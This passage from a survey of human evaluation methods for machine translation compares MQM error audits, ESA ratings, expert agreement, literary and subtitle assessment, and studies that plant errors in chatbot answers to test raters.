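The formula can produce a misleading score even when the rater marks every error. In one segment, one wrong German verb affected two words, so the rater marked both, and the formula would have counted the mistake twice. She gave the segment 70. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so repeating a faulty paragraph doubles the penalty even though the quality of the text is unchanged.

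How the raters weighed major against minor errors hardly matters here, because on average they came almost exactly to MQM's ratio of 5 to 1 without knowing the formula. Kocmi's team found that weights of 4.8 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one best predicted the raters' scores from their marks.

ESA is therefore more useful for ranking systems than for finding errors. Its raters left random words unmarked in 44% of cases, so the hospital could hardly rely on them to catch a wrong number of days. Their marks overlapped with only 29% of those in the reference audit. The new MQM audit did little better, at 32%, partly because the reference team had marked about seven times as many errors.

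### Time and money

Estimates of the time saved depend on how one handles breaks and slow annotators. The median time per segment, pooled across all annotators, was 38 seconds for MQM and 29 seconds for ESA. Averaging each annotator's median instead gives 49 and 34 seconds.

Pay made a bigger difference than speed. The ESA raters received a standard commercial translator's wage, and the MQM professionals twice as much per hour. On the second set of times, the cost of an ESA segment relative to an MQM segment was therefore

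$$\frac{34 \times 1}{49 \times 2} \approx 0.35$$

At equal pay it would have been 0.69. The saving of about two thirds is close to that of professional SQM ratings in 2020, though the two studies measured cost differently. ESA also produces error marks, and it can be used where no one has MQM training, as is often the case for smaller languages.

### How much expertise the raters had

These results don't support using untrained crowds, because every ESA rater knew both languages, ten of the eighteen were translators, and Kocmi's team describe the other eight as experienced annotators. The study shows, for one language pair, that an organiser can skip training raters in MQM categories. It provides no evidence that ESA would have made the 2020 Chinese–English crowd's ratings reliable.

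*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a later test in which an AI model produced three translations of each text with increasing numbers of errors, so the order of quality was known in advance. Ten bilingual speakers who were new to the software rated 540 translations with ESA. The three versions averaged 95, 69 and 33 points in one interface and 92, 65 and 34 in the other. The raters got the order right, but gaps of about 30 points are easy to see, and competing systems are often only a point or two apart.

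In *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015) had nine novices mark errors by type and severity in 29 student translations of a French news story. The novices were native English speakers with advanced French but no formal translation training, and most were university students. They received less than an hour of instruction and took an average of 12.1 minutes per translation.

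Two certified translators served as the experts, but they marked only one of the 29 translations. They gave it 66.9% and 58.3%, an average of 62.6%, and the novices averaged 61.6%. Mariana and colleagues conclude that novices can use MQM validly. The abstract mentions correlations between novices and experts, but the paper reports no coefficient, and with only one translation in common there was nothing to correlate. The statistical test adds little evidence. The paper gives t = 2.36 with 7 degrees of freedom and p = 0.91, but that t corresponds to a p of about 0.05. The 2.36 is probably the threshold for significance, printed in place of the result.

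The evidence on reliability is better but less favorable to the novices, some of whom were much harsher than others. On a scale from 0 to 9, after adjustment for who had rated which translations, the harshest novice averaged 4.0 and the most lenient 8.1. A student's mark would therefore have depended heavily on who rated the translation. However, most novices were fairly consistent in how harsh they were, and most translations had two raters, in changing pairs, so a statistical model could estimate each novice's harshness and correct for it. The study suggests that novices who know both languages can produce usable averages after such a correction. It is still unclear whether they rank translations as experts do.

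### Marks suggested by an AI model

ESA raters spend much of their time searching for errors. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried to shorten the search by having a program based on GPT-4 mark suspected errors in the same 13 translations. Twenty-one professional translators then corrected the marks and gave the scores themselves. The program tends to mark too much by design, because deleting a wrong mark is quicker than finding a missed error.

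The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but this overstates the time saved because the program had supplied most of the marks. The average number of marks per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63.

Raters also agreed more, with the rank correlation between the scores of two independent groups rising from 0.376 to 0.533. Some of this increase may reflect better ratings, but people who start from the same suggestions will agree more even if the suggestions are wrong. One sign of such shared bias was that the assisted raters and the program both ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, whereas the reference audit had ranked the human translation first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems that use the same model as the program.

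The researchers found little evidence that raters accepted the suggestions blindly. When the researchers planted random words and left them unmarked, the raters marked 71% of these words, compared with 56% in the original ESA study. But the raters scored the damaged version lower in only 76% of cases, down from 86%. The original study used bilingual annotators, so the difference in raters may explain either result.

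A larger saving came from not showing raters every segment. The program found no errors in 24% of segments, and raters also marked no errors in 88% of these. When Zouhar and colleagues gave all such segments a score of 100, the order of only one pair of systems changed. Skipping these segments would cut the budget by almost a quarter. That is sensible for ranking systems, but it would not suit the hospital, which would never see the errors in the other 12% of the skipped segments.

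### Several translations side by side

In contrastive ESA, raters see several translations of the same document side by side and mark and score each one. They read the source only once, and after seeing an error in one translation they may notice it more easily in another. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA* on nine machine translations and one human translation from English into Japanese. The raters were professional translators.

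| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters' scores | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | joint 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 3rd |

Showing three translations at a time worked best and took 31% less time than showing one. This comparison makes the saving look a little larger than it would against ordinary ESA. The baseline was the new procedure with one translation on screen, which also has more detailed guidelines and a scale in steps of five points. In a smaller test, this baseline took 167 seconds per segment, while ordinary ESA took 151. If the same ratio held in the main test, the saving over ordinary ESA would be closer to a quarter.

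The last column, derived from the published average scores, shows that the human translation rose from fifth to third when raters could compare it with others. This is intriguing because raters have often underrated human translators. However, the scores were close enough for the change to be chance, and there is no MQM audit of these translations to show which rank is right. The experiment measured speed and consistency, so it doesn't show that contrastive ESA agrees better with experts.

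Side-by-side judging also creates a small bias. A translation scored about half a point lower when it appeared beside stronger ones. Grouping translations at random spreads this bias evenly across the systems.

### The WMT campaigns of 2025 and 2026

WMT has adopted ESA, but even at the lower price it couldn't afford to have people rate every system in 2025, when 36 teams took part. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems human raters would see, usually 18 per language pair. For English into Egyptian Arabic, that was 18 of 37. Some teams had tuned their systems to the same metrics, so a system could be chosen over a better one because of that tuning.

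Zouhar and Kocmi report that the human evaluation involved 158 users over two months. *Contrastive ESA* suggests that they were not a lay crowd, since it describes its own professional translators as similar to the raters in WMT's campaigns. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the resulting ESA data cover 14 language pairs.

For the next campaign, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate all submitted systems except obvious outliers, using contrastive ESA. To keep this affordable, raters would see the weaker systems less and less as results came in, which leaves more of the budget for systems that are close in the ranking. However, Zouhar and Kocmi warn that ordinary significance tests are no longer strictly valid when early results decide what raters see next. And if strong systems appear beside other strong systems more often, the half-point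 penalty for being shown beside good systems no longer affects all systems equally. Even this small penalty could matter, because the two best systems in the Japanese test were at most 0.8 points apart.

*In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 rated items and 561,481 error marks for 48 systems in the published data from the WMT campaign. Of the marks, 49.1% were graded major. None has an error type, so a developer can see where a system failed and how badly, but has to work out what kind of mistake it made. WMT spent its budget on covering many systems and texts, which suits a ranking but left only 19.2% of the segment translations with more than one annotation.

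## How far expert audits agree with one another

An expert audit can serve as the standard for cheaper ratings only if a second team of experts would produce much the same audit. In the ESA experiment, the new MQM audit did not match the reference audit that closely on individual segments. It agreed with the reference slightly less than WMT's plain holistic scores did.

### One scheme, two teams

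Two teams of professional auditors applied MQM to the same translations. The reference team marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new team 0.53, a ratio of 6.4, which Kocmi's team round up to seven in *Error Span Annotation*. The average penalty was 7.1 points in the reference audit and 1.2 in the new one. About a third of the errors in each audit were major, so the new team didn't just skip trivial errors.

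Kocmi's team attribute the gap mainly to the people involved, although the two audit teams also used different software. The gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a system, because the same translations look excellent in one audit and mediocre in the other. It hardly affected rankings, since the two audits put nearly all pairs of systems in the same order.

The new auditors were not very consistent with themselves either. When they repeated their work two months later, they marked the same place again in only 29% of cases and gave it the same severity and category in 12%.

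### A slower audit by selected linguists

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested what happens when auditors are chosen more strictly and take more time. The study used 497 English segments of news, literature, social media and speech from WMT's 2024 campaign. Each segment had eight Russian translations, one by a human and seven by the highest-rated machine translation systems, for a total of 3,976.

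Thirteen professional translators with relevant degrees did the audit, after passing an editing test and an interview. They used a new scheme called RATE, in which the rater marks each error, assigns it to one of eleven categories and grades its severity from 1 (debatable) to 5 (critical). The rater then gives one score out of 100 for accuracy and another for fluency. Popov and colleagues convert the marks into an MQM penalty by counting severities 4 and 5 as major errors and 2 and 3 as minor, and ignoring 1.

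A larger group of in-house raters judged the same translations with ESA. They were native Russian speakers who had tested as advanced in English, but they were not required to have a degree or experience in translation. They were not quite lay raters, because they had received standard training in rating translations. WMT's own ESA ratings are a third set.

| | WMT raters (ESA) | In-house raters (ESA) | Selected linguists (RATE) |
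|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Groups of systems told apart by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups of systems told apart by MQM penalty | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The 34 seconds may come from different raters. Kocmi's team measured exactly that time for ESA in their English–German experiment, and Popov and colleagues cite their paper for it. A later study with three of the same authors (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026, in *Beyond Prompts*) gives about 68 seconds for English–Russian at WMT in 2025. The linguists may have taken about six times as long as WMT's raters, not eleven.

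The last two rows of the table show how many groups of systems differed significantly from one another. WMT's overall scores separated only one system from the other seven, while the linguists' penalties separated all eight, including some with very close averages, such as Claude 3.5 (9.27) and the human translation (9.38). The test can separate these two because it compares the ranks of individual scores instead of the averages, but this is weak evidence that one translation is better.

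Popov and colleagues say that their experts' assessments differ substantially from standard evaluations, but they differ much less in the order of the systems than in the number of errors and the statistical certainty. In the published rankings by overall score, WMT's quick ratings put 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as the linguists' scores did, and so did the in-house ratings. Within the linguists' slower audit, scores and penalties agree on 26 pairs, only one more. They disagree on the other two because the human translation ranks first by score and third by penalty.

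Five of the six authors work for Yandex, whose translation system was one of the eight. There is little sign that the linguists favoured it. They ranked it fifth by both measures, while WMT's raters had ranked it fifth by score and sixth by penalty. The in-house raters ranked it higher, fourth by score and third by penalty. The paper also proposes a new total, the sum of all severities, which gives more weight to fluency than MQM does. Yandex ranks fourth on that total.

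### Qualification, time and protocol

The in-house raters marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters did using the same method. Popov and colleagues infer that the choice of raters may matter even more than the choice of method. The evidence only partly supports this, because the in-house raters also had guidelines with Russian examples and, in a departure from WMT's procedure, saw all eight translations of a segment together.

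They also spent about four times as long on each segment, if the figure of 34 seconds is right. But raters who find more errors need more time to mark them, so the study doesn't show how many more errors WMT's raters would have found if they had been told to slow down.

The linguists and the in-house raters differed in qualifications, time taken and protocol. The linguists took 2.6 times as long and marked 1.4 times as many errors. The two groups marked almost the same number of major errors, so nearly all the additional ones were minor or debatable. The comparison of major errors is itself uncertain, because the linguists could give an error of middling severity a 3, which counts as minor, whereas the in-house raters had to choose between minor and major.

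A more telling comparison is whether the groups marked the same errors:

- The linguists marked 65% of the errors that the in-house raters had found, and the in-house raters marked 52% of the linguists' errors.
- When Popov and colleagues had other in-house raters repeat the work, the marks of two in-house raters overlapped by 59%.

In-house raters agreed with linguists about as well as they agreed with one another. There is no comparable figure for agreement between linguists, because only one linguist audited each segment.

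The linguists also marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had found, while WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors the linguists found. The 90% overstates agreement, because the calculation counts a segment as full agreement whenever WMT's raters marked nothing in it. WMT's raters averaged 0.65 marks per segment, so they must have left at least a third of the segments unmarked.

### Experts and assessors with the same scheme

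*Beyond Prompts* provides the missing comparison between experts. The researchers, again mostly from Yandex, wanted a benchmark for AI programs that evaluate translations. They chose 300 difficult English segments with two Russian translations each, and three professional translators audited every translation with RATE. "Assessors" with the same qualifications as the earlier in-house raters also used RATE. In all, 35 experts and 82 assessors took part.

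| Rater compared with an expert | Share of the expert's errors found | Share of the expert's serious errors found | Same translation judged better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 47% | 65% | 75% |
| Assessor who saw both translations | 39% | 56% | 68% |
| Assessor who saw one at a time | 32% | 50% | 65% |
| WMT rater (ESA) | 12% | 27% | 43% |

Serious errors are those with a severity of 4 or 5. The last column is based on penalties, which disadvantages WMT's raters. ESA is meant to rank translations by score, and raters who mark few errors produce many ties. This probably explains why their figure is below the 50% expected from guessing.

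An expert missed 53% of the errors that another expert marked, including about a third of the serious ones. Assessors did worse, but the difference (8 points in the first column) is small compared with the disagreement among experts. Assessors' marks were also no more likely to be rejected, since an expert confirmed 47% of them and 44% of another expert's.

The experts and assessors used the same scheme, so the scheme can't explain the difference between them. The difference could still come from qualification, time or both, because the experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the assessors 5. Seeing both translations together improved the assessors' detection by about as much as expertise did, which suggests that part of the in-house raters' lead over WMT's raters in the earlier study came from the side-by-side display.

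*Beyond Prompts* puts the cost of one pass over 10,000 translated segments at $48,920 for experts and $6,500 for assessors. Seven assessors could therefore rate every segment for less than the cost of one expert.

Experts also disagreed about how bad an error was. When one expert marked a serious error, another expert marked it too 65% of the time, but graded it 3 or higher only 54% of the time. In the other 11% of cases, the second expert noticed the error but thought it trivial.

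### Errors that experts miss the first time

Two experts' lists of errors can differ because the experts have different standards or because each overlooks things. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, investigated this by giving professional translators finished MQM audits to correct. The audits covered news from WMT's 2023 campaign, and all the translators regularly did this kind of work. Some received their own audit and others a colleague's, without being told whose it was.

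| Change, as a share of the errors already marked | Own audit, Chinese–English | Own audit, English–German | Colleague's audit, Chinese–English | Colleague's audit, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Changed | 8% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Added | 30% | 41% | 59% | 55% |

Missed errors seem to be a large part of the problem. When raters revised their own marks, they removed only about a tenth of them but added three or four times as many as they removed. For English–German, the first pass therefore contained only about 69% of the errors on the same rater's final list (if the first list had 100 errors, 90 of them would remain in a final list of 131).

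The second look also increased agreement between different experts. Riley and colleagues compared audits that had no rater in common, so the agreement could not come from starting with the same list. For English–German, the overlap between the experts' marks rose from 0.32 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 after one expert had reviewed his own audit and another had reviewed a colleague's. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but the experts also agreed more often on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another, in 66% of cases rather than 57%.

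Raters who correct an existing list of errors may leave false ones in place. Riley and colleagues planted false "major" errors where none of the three original auditors had marked any. On average, raters left 13% of these untouched for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, though one rater left 79%.

### Agreement in other languages and schemes

The English–Russian and English–German evidence may be unrepresentative, but a broader check in October 2026 found similar problems. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, by researchers at Apple, measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.667 is the usual minimum. Agreement on MQM scores from WMT's 2023 data was well below that, as was agreement on the 2025 ESA scores for nearly all language pairs and types of text. The researchers concede that 0.667 may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.

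In the 2023 data, auditors agreed more on major errors than on minor ones. They agreed even less on which segments had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for minor errors. The segments were several paragraphs long, and at that length at least one auditor will usually find an error even in a nearly perfect text. This is a problem because good AI systems differ mainly in small errors, on which the audits are least reliable.

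The Apple researchers also had professionals audit web texts twice in 70 language pairs. For English into Hindi and into Thai, agreement between the two rounds was near zero or negative. An AI evaluator agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that something had gone wrong in one of them, a problem that a single round would not have revealed.

High agreement can be misleading too. For English into Egyptian Arabic, alpha was above 0.90 for every type of text. But about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and raters had to score those zero. They agreed because they were applying a simple rule, so the high alpha is weak evidence of how well they would agree on ordinary errors.

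*LQM* reports better agreement on where errors are, with an F1 of 0.82 for overlapping marks. The F1 falls to 0.39 when the marks must also have the same type and severity. Auditors can therefore agree fairly well on which passages are faulty but disagree on the penalties, which are what get correlated with lay ratings.

### Reading a correlation with an audit

If lay ratings correlate poorly with an audit, the ratings may be noisy, the audit may be noisy, or the two may measure different things. The correlation alone can't show which. It helps to have a second team of experts repeat at least part of the audit and to compare the lay raters' agreement with the experts' agreement among themselves. (Statisticians can also correct a correlation for noise, but they need repeated ratings to do so.)

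This changes how one should read some of the earlier results. On individual segments in the ESA experiment, holistic scores agreed only weakly with the expert audit (tau 0.209), but a second expert audit did no better (0.189). In the 2020 Chinese–English comparison, the crowd's ranking hardly agreed with the audit's. An unstable audit can't explain that result, because separate professionals using the same holistic scale as the crowd came close to reproducing the audit's ranking.

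When experts agree little with one another, their level of agreement is also easy to match. In *Beyond Prompts*, a combination of three AI models overlapped more with an expert's marks (an F1 of 0.52) than another expert did (0.46), and its developers describe this as expert-level performance. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* warns against treating such results as proof that a program can replace people when people agree so little. The same caution applies when lay raters agree with an expert as well as another expert does.

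The MQM team that marked 0.53 errors per segment cost nearly three times as much as the ESA raters but reproduced the reference audit no better. An audit therefore doesn't deserve more trust than a rating just because it lists errors. An organiser who can't give specialists several minutes per segment might do better to ask them for an overall score.

A score isn't enough for the hospital with the translated leaflet, because it needs to find where the leaflet gives the wrong number of days. But if one professional misses about a third of the serious errors that another would mark, a single audit isn't enough either. The hospital would be sensible to pass the first translator's list of errors to a second translator. In Riley and colleagues' experiment, a second translator added more errors to the list than the first did on rereading.

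## Literary and spoken translation: what an error count can miss

The hospital can work from a list of errors because a leaflet without errors is good enough, but a novel without errors can still be a poor read. Suppose the narrator of a comic novel is sly in the original but only polite in the translation. Each sentence is accurate and grammatical, so an MQM auditor may find no words to highlight and give a penalty of 0.

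A brilliant solution scores no better than a dull but correct one in an error count, because the best possible score is 0. Waddington's Method A, which gave points back for good solutions, was an exception. An error count can also penalize deliberate choices. Zhang, Zhao and Eger report in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) that professional translators were wary of counting errors in good literary translations, because translators sometimes leave something out or shift the meaning on purpose to make a passage work in the new language.

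The case for overall ratings is strongest for literary and spoken translation. If part of a translation's quality lies in the whole text or in its effect on an audience, an overall rating can reflect something that an error count misses. There is some evidence that the whole matters. Karpinska and Iyyer (2023), in *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, had GPT-3.5 translate literary paragraphs either whole or sentence by sentence. Translators judged the whole-paragraph versions better across 18 language pairs. But they both marked errors and stated preferences, so the result doesn't show that the error marks missed anything.

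### Students and professionals on literary paragraphs

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of judging the same translations of 188 paragraphs from classic and contemporary books. The translations covered four language pairs and included both published human translations and the output of nine machine translation systems. One student per language pair marked errors under MQM and gave SQM scores, paying particular attention to style. On a smaller sample, the students also used best–worst scaling, picking the best and worst of four or five translations of a paragraph. Professional translators gave SQM scores in three of the language pairs, but only for the human translations and those from the strongest systems.

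The researchers assumed that an experienced translator does better than a machine, so they judged each method by how often it ranked the human translation above those of the strongest machines, including GPT-4o and DeepL.

| Human version preferred | Students, MQM | Students, SQM | Students, best–worst | Professionals, SQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
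| English–German | 35.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| German–Chinese | 30.0% | 25.0% | 95.0% | – |
| English–Chinese | 45.8% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Mean | 42.7% | 42.5% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

Expertise made a large difference. In the three pairs that professionals rated, the students' SQM scores were higher for the human version in 48% of cases on average, compared with 94% for the professionals' scores. Replacing the students' MQM error lists with SQM's overall scores made no difference on average, even though SQM is much simpler. That result doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that simpler schemes work better.

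Having to choose did help. Ties count against MQM and SQM in this table and were probably common, since the students' average SQM scores for human translations and GPT-4o were only 0.4 points apart. In best–worst scaling, the student has to name one translation as the best. Guessing would produce a much lower figure than 82%, so the students could evidently see a difference that didn't show up in their scores. Some of the gain over SQM may still come from ruling out ties.

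The experiment included no expert MQM audit to compare with the professionals' scores. The professionals marked errors freely, without MQM's categories, because translators were unfamiliar with the scheme. The students' poor MQM results may therefore be due as much to the students as to MQM.

The students ranked whole systems well enough. Like the professionals, they gave the human translations the highest average score and GPT-4o the second highest, although the professionals saw a much wider gap between the two (1.8 points). The usual agreement figures would not have revealed this difference. On individual segments, tau between students' and professionals' SQM scores averaged 0.36, and tau between two students averaged 0.35. By that measure, students agreed with professionals about as much as with each other, even though the two groups differed greatly on whether the human version was better.

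An automatic error count had the same weakness to a greater degree. Zhang and colleagues used a program that has GPT-4o mini list errors in the style of MQM. Its scores correlated moderately with the students' MQM scores (taus from 0.38 to 0.59 in the version adapted to literature), but it scored the human translation above the strongest machines' output in under 10% of cases.

All these percentages depend on the assumption that the human version is always better. If a machine produced the better paragraph, a rater who preferred it would count as wrong. The samples are also small, with 15 to 23 paragraphs per language pair for best–worst scaling.

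### Ordinary readers and thirty pages of a novel

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 avid readers through the freelancing platform Upwork and gave them two English versions of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. One version was the published translation, and the other came from a pipeline in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated, reviewed and revised the text. Each excerpt ran to about 8,000 words, or thirty pages, which is closer to how people read fiction than comparing single paragraphs.

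Two readers judged each book. They read both versions in full, in opposite orders, and chose the one they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the same text in passages of about 300 words, highlighted good and poor wording, and chose again.

Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, which could be chance, and in 522 of 772 comparisons of passages, which is very unlikely to be chance. The assumption behind the previous experiment therefore holds on average but not for every passage, at least with newer AI models. Readers chose the machine translation in about a third of the passage comparisons, and 88% of the time for one novel.

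The highlights can be used to test whether a list captures a reader's preference. For each version, Ferstler and colleagues subtracted the number of words marked poor from the number marked good. Excluding ties, readers preferred the version with the higher result in 91.5% of cases. This is evidence that a list can capture literary quality, at least for short passages. However, each reader marked the words and chose a version in one sitting, so her marks may partly justify a preference she had already formed.

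The list also differed from an MQM audit by letting readers mark what they liked. They highlighted 108 good words per thousand in the human translations and 69 in the machine translations. But counting only poor wording would also have favoured the human translations on average, with 43 words per thousand against 101 in the machine translations. An error count might therefore work for fiction if it covered everything that bothers readers, though auditors would not necessarily mark the same things.

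Anything that only a holistic judgment can capture should appear in the verdicts on whole excerpts, but those verdicts were the least consistent part of the experiment. The two readers of a book preferred the same version of a passage 64% of the time, but they agreed on the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Ferstler and colleagues see this disagreement as part of literary judgment, since readers differ in how much an uneven text bothers them. That is plausible, but it means that whole-text ratings require a lot of reading. If the true preference for human translation is 63%, a study needs about 110 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and each comparison means reading sixty pages.

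Readers' beliefs about authorship also make their verdicts harder to interpret. After reading both versions, readers correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases, but in 28 of 30 they thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have favoured what they took to be human work, or assumed that the better text must be human.

Readers who see only the English translation can't tell whether it is accurate. Their preferences measure the reading experience, which matters to a publisher, but a publisher who also owes the author a faithful translation still needs someone to compare it with the original.

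Programs cannot yet replace the readers either. In *LiTransProQA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that automatic metrics give more weight to mechanical accuracy than to artistic expression and overrate machine translation. To correct this, they built a metric from questions about literary quality. In Ferstler and colleagues' experiment, that metric also favoured the machine translations. The test was not neutral, however, because the pipeline had used a modified version of the same metric to decide which passages needed revision.

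### Rating subtitles as they appear

The audience of a live talk has even less opportunity to check the translation. Subtitles from a simultaneous translation system arrive late, disappear quickly and sometimes change while people are reading them. An auditor who reads the final text at leisure will not notice these problems.

In continuous rating, people score a translation as they follow it. Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022), in *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation*, had 14 Czech speakers follow German recordings with live Czech subtitles, 115 minutes in all. The participants heard the original sound and could not pause. Whenever their opinion of the subtitles changed, they pressed one of four buttons, from 0 ("I do not understand at all") to 3 ("OK").

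To check whether the ratings reflected understanding, the researchers had a teacher of German write factual questions from the original recordings, about one for every 30 seconds. Viewers answered about a third of the questions correctly after watching live. With unlimited time to study the translation, one person could answer 59%, and two people's combined answers covered 81%. Much of the information was in the translation but didn't reach the live audience, a loss that an audit of the text would miss.

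Javorský and colleagues then compared each answer with the viewer's rating at the moment the speaker gave the information. Ratings were significantly related to correct answers among the four viewers who knew some German (p = 0.03), but not among the ten with little or no German (p = 0.12). The researchers suggest that viewers without German could judge only how smoothly the subtitles read, whereas the others could hear when the translation went wrong.

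The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers ran eight such tests, four per group, and only one gave a p-value below 0.05. There would be about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one such result even if the ratings were unrelated to comprehension. They describe the study as a pilot. If they are right, the people who most need a translation are poor judges of whether it has informed them, so a holistic rating from the real audience needs to be accompanied by a comprehension test.

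### Direct Assessment and MQM for translated talks

In *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks*, Sperber, Bojar and colleagues (2024) collected DA scores for competing systems at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). They covered three language pairs and compared the scores with two other kinds of rating where these existed.

| Language pair | DA raters | MQM | Continuous rating |
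|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 33 professional translators | None | 5 simultaneous systems |
| English–Japanese | 11 professional translators | 4 simultaneous systems | None |
| English–Chinese | 33 professional translators | None | None |

For English–Japanese, the systems' DA scores agreed very closely with their MQM penalties, with a Pearson correlation of −0.97 (negative because MQM counts errors). For English–German, DA correlated with continuous rating at 0.95. The continuous raters were native German speakers fluent in English who listened to the talks, while the DA raters only read text.

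With only four or five systems, a Pearson correlation can be high just because one system is far worse than the others. For the same four English–Japanese systems, DA scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with an automatic metric that compares wording with a reference translation. The rank correlation was only 0.20, so the two measures hardly agreed on the systems' order. Sperber and colleagues give only the Pearson correlation between DA and MQM, which is also based on just 107 segments, so it isn't clear that DA and MQM ranked the systems alike.

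The comparison is consistent with the 2020 news results, in which professionals' overall scores ranked systems much as MQM did. It provides no evidence about lay raters, since every DA rater was a professional translator, and it doesn't test agreement on individual segments.

These comparisons have done most to support the use of automatic metrics. In *MT Metrics Correlate with Human Ratings of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Macháček, Bojar and Dabre found that metrics designed for written translation correlated well with continuous ratings from 2022. Ahmad, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* that the organisers relied on both studies when they made one such metric, COMET, the main measure for translating recorded speech. The organisers still had humans assess each team's best entry.

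### A crowd that ranked the human translation last

Lay raters did much worse in an experiment with spoken output. For *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) hired Mechanical Turk workers to rate ten sets of German–English translations from WMT's 2022 campaign, nine by machines and one by a human. One group read the translations, and another heard a computer voice read them aloud. Both groups gave each translation a DA score by comparing it with a written reference.

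Most of the workers were unreliable. Haq and colleagues filtered them with damaged copies, as in Graham's earlier Mechanical Turk study, but made the damage by replacing random words. Only 42 of 225 workers passed in the reading experiment and 48 of 242 in the listening one, fewer than a fifth each time. The researchers rejected careless work without paying for it, so the failures wasted their time more than their money.

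Even the workers who passed ranked the human translation last of ten in both experiments, significantly below every machine. Haq and colleagues argue that listening helps raters tell systems apart, but the gain was small. Of the 36 pairs of machines, 14 differed significantly in the listening experiment and 12 in the reading one. When the researchers repeated the listening experiment, the new scores correlated only weakly with the old.

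The reference text is an obvious possible cause of the low ranking, as it was in WMT's 2020 Chinese–English ratings, and Haq and colleagues point to the crowd's preference for literal translation. But the reference can't by itself explain the fall from sixth to last, because WMT's official crowd ratings for 2022 also used one and ranked the same human translation sixth, significantly above three machines and significantly below only one. The reference may still have lowered the human translation's ratings in all three evaluations.

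Noise explains some of the remaining disagreement, since Haq and colleagues had roughly 350 to 550 ratings per system and WMT had 2,100. Tau with WMT's order, calculated from the published ranks, is −0.16 for the reading experiment and −0.11 for the listening one, so neither reproduced the earlier ranking at all. But the human translation trailed by too much in both experiments for random error in single ratings to be the only cause. Both experiments used the same sample of segments, which may have suited the machines, and a similar pool of workers.

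The quality check may even have favoured workers who scored only by resemblance to the reference. Such workers will easily spot randomly replaced words and pass, but will then mark down any translator who chose different words. Showing raters the German original instead of the reference would remove the temptation to score this way, but they would have to know German. Even then, they might not rank the human translation first, since the 2020 Chinese–English crowd underrated human translators despite having the source text.

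## Chatbot answers with planted errors and unsupported citations

When a crowd ranks a human translation below every machine translation, researchers can suspect bias but can't prove it, because the evidence against the crowd is another group's opinion. They can avoid this problem by planting an error in a chatbot's answer. If they replace a true statement with a false one and change nothing else, the original is better, and a rater who prefers the altered version has made a mistake.

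The translation studies used planted errors mainly to weed out careless raters, who failed to notice missing phrases or random words. Testing whether raters catch false facts requires subtler errors, since a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to pick out the important facts in a correct answer and falsify more of them at each step. In an answer about the Fourth of July, the date of the Declaration of Independence first becomes August 5, 1776, then August 5, 1781, and in the last version the colonies escape Spanish rule. This produces five versions in a known order of quality. Gharsallah and colleagues built the method to test automatic metrics, but it would work equally well for testing human raters.

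We know for certain which of two answers is better only when they are identical apart from the planted errors. Planting errors doesn't show whether a wrong date is worse than three spelling mistakes, or whether a short correct answer is better than a long one with a small slip. Those comparisons depend on judgments about what matters, as do the weights in an error audit.

### Length, grammar and false facts

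Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors to test both crowd workers and better-qualified raters. The answers date from 2023, when Wu and Aji released the first version of the paper. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in six ways:

- correctly
- with one minor factual error, such as a wrong number or an invented name
- with about three minor factual errors
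- with about three major factual errors, such as the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day against stress
- correctly but with spelling mistakes
- correctly but with bad grammar

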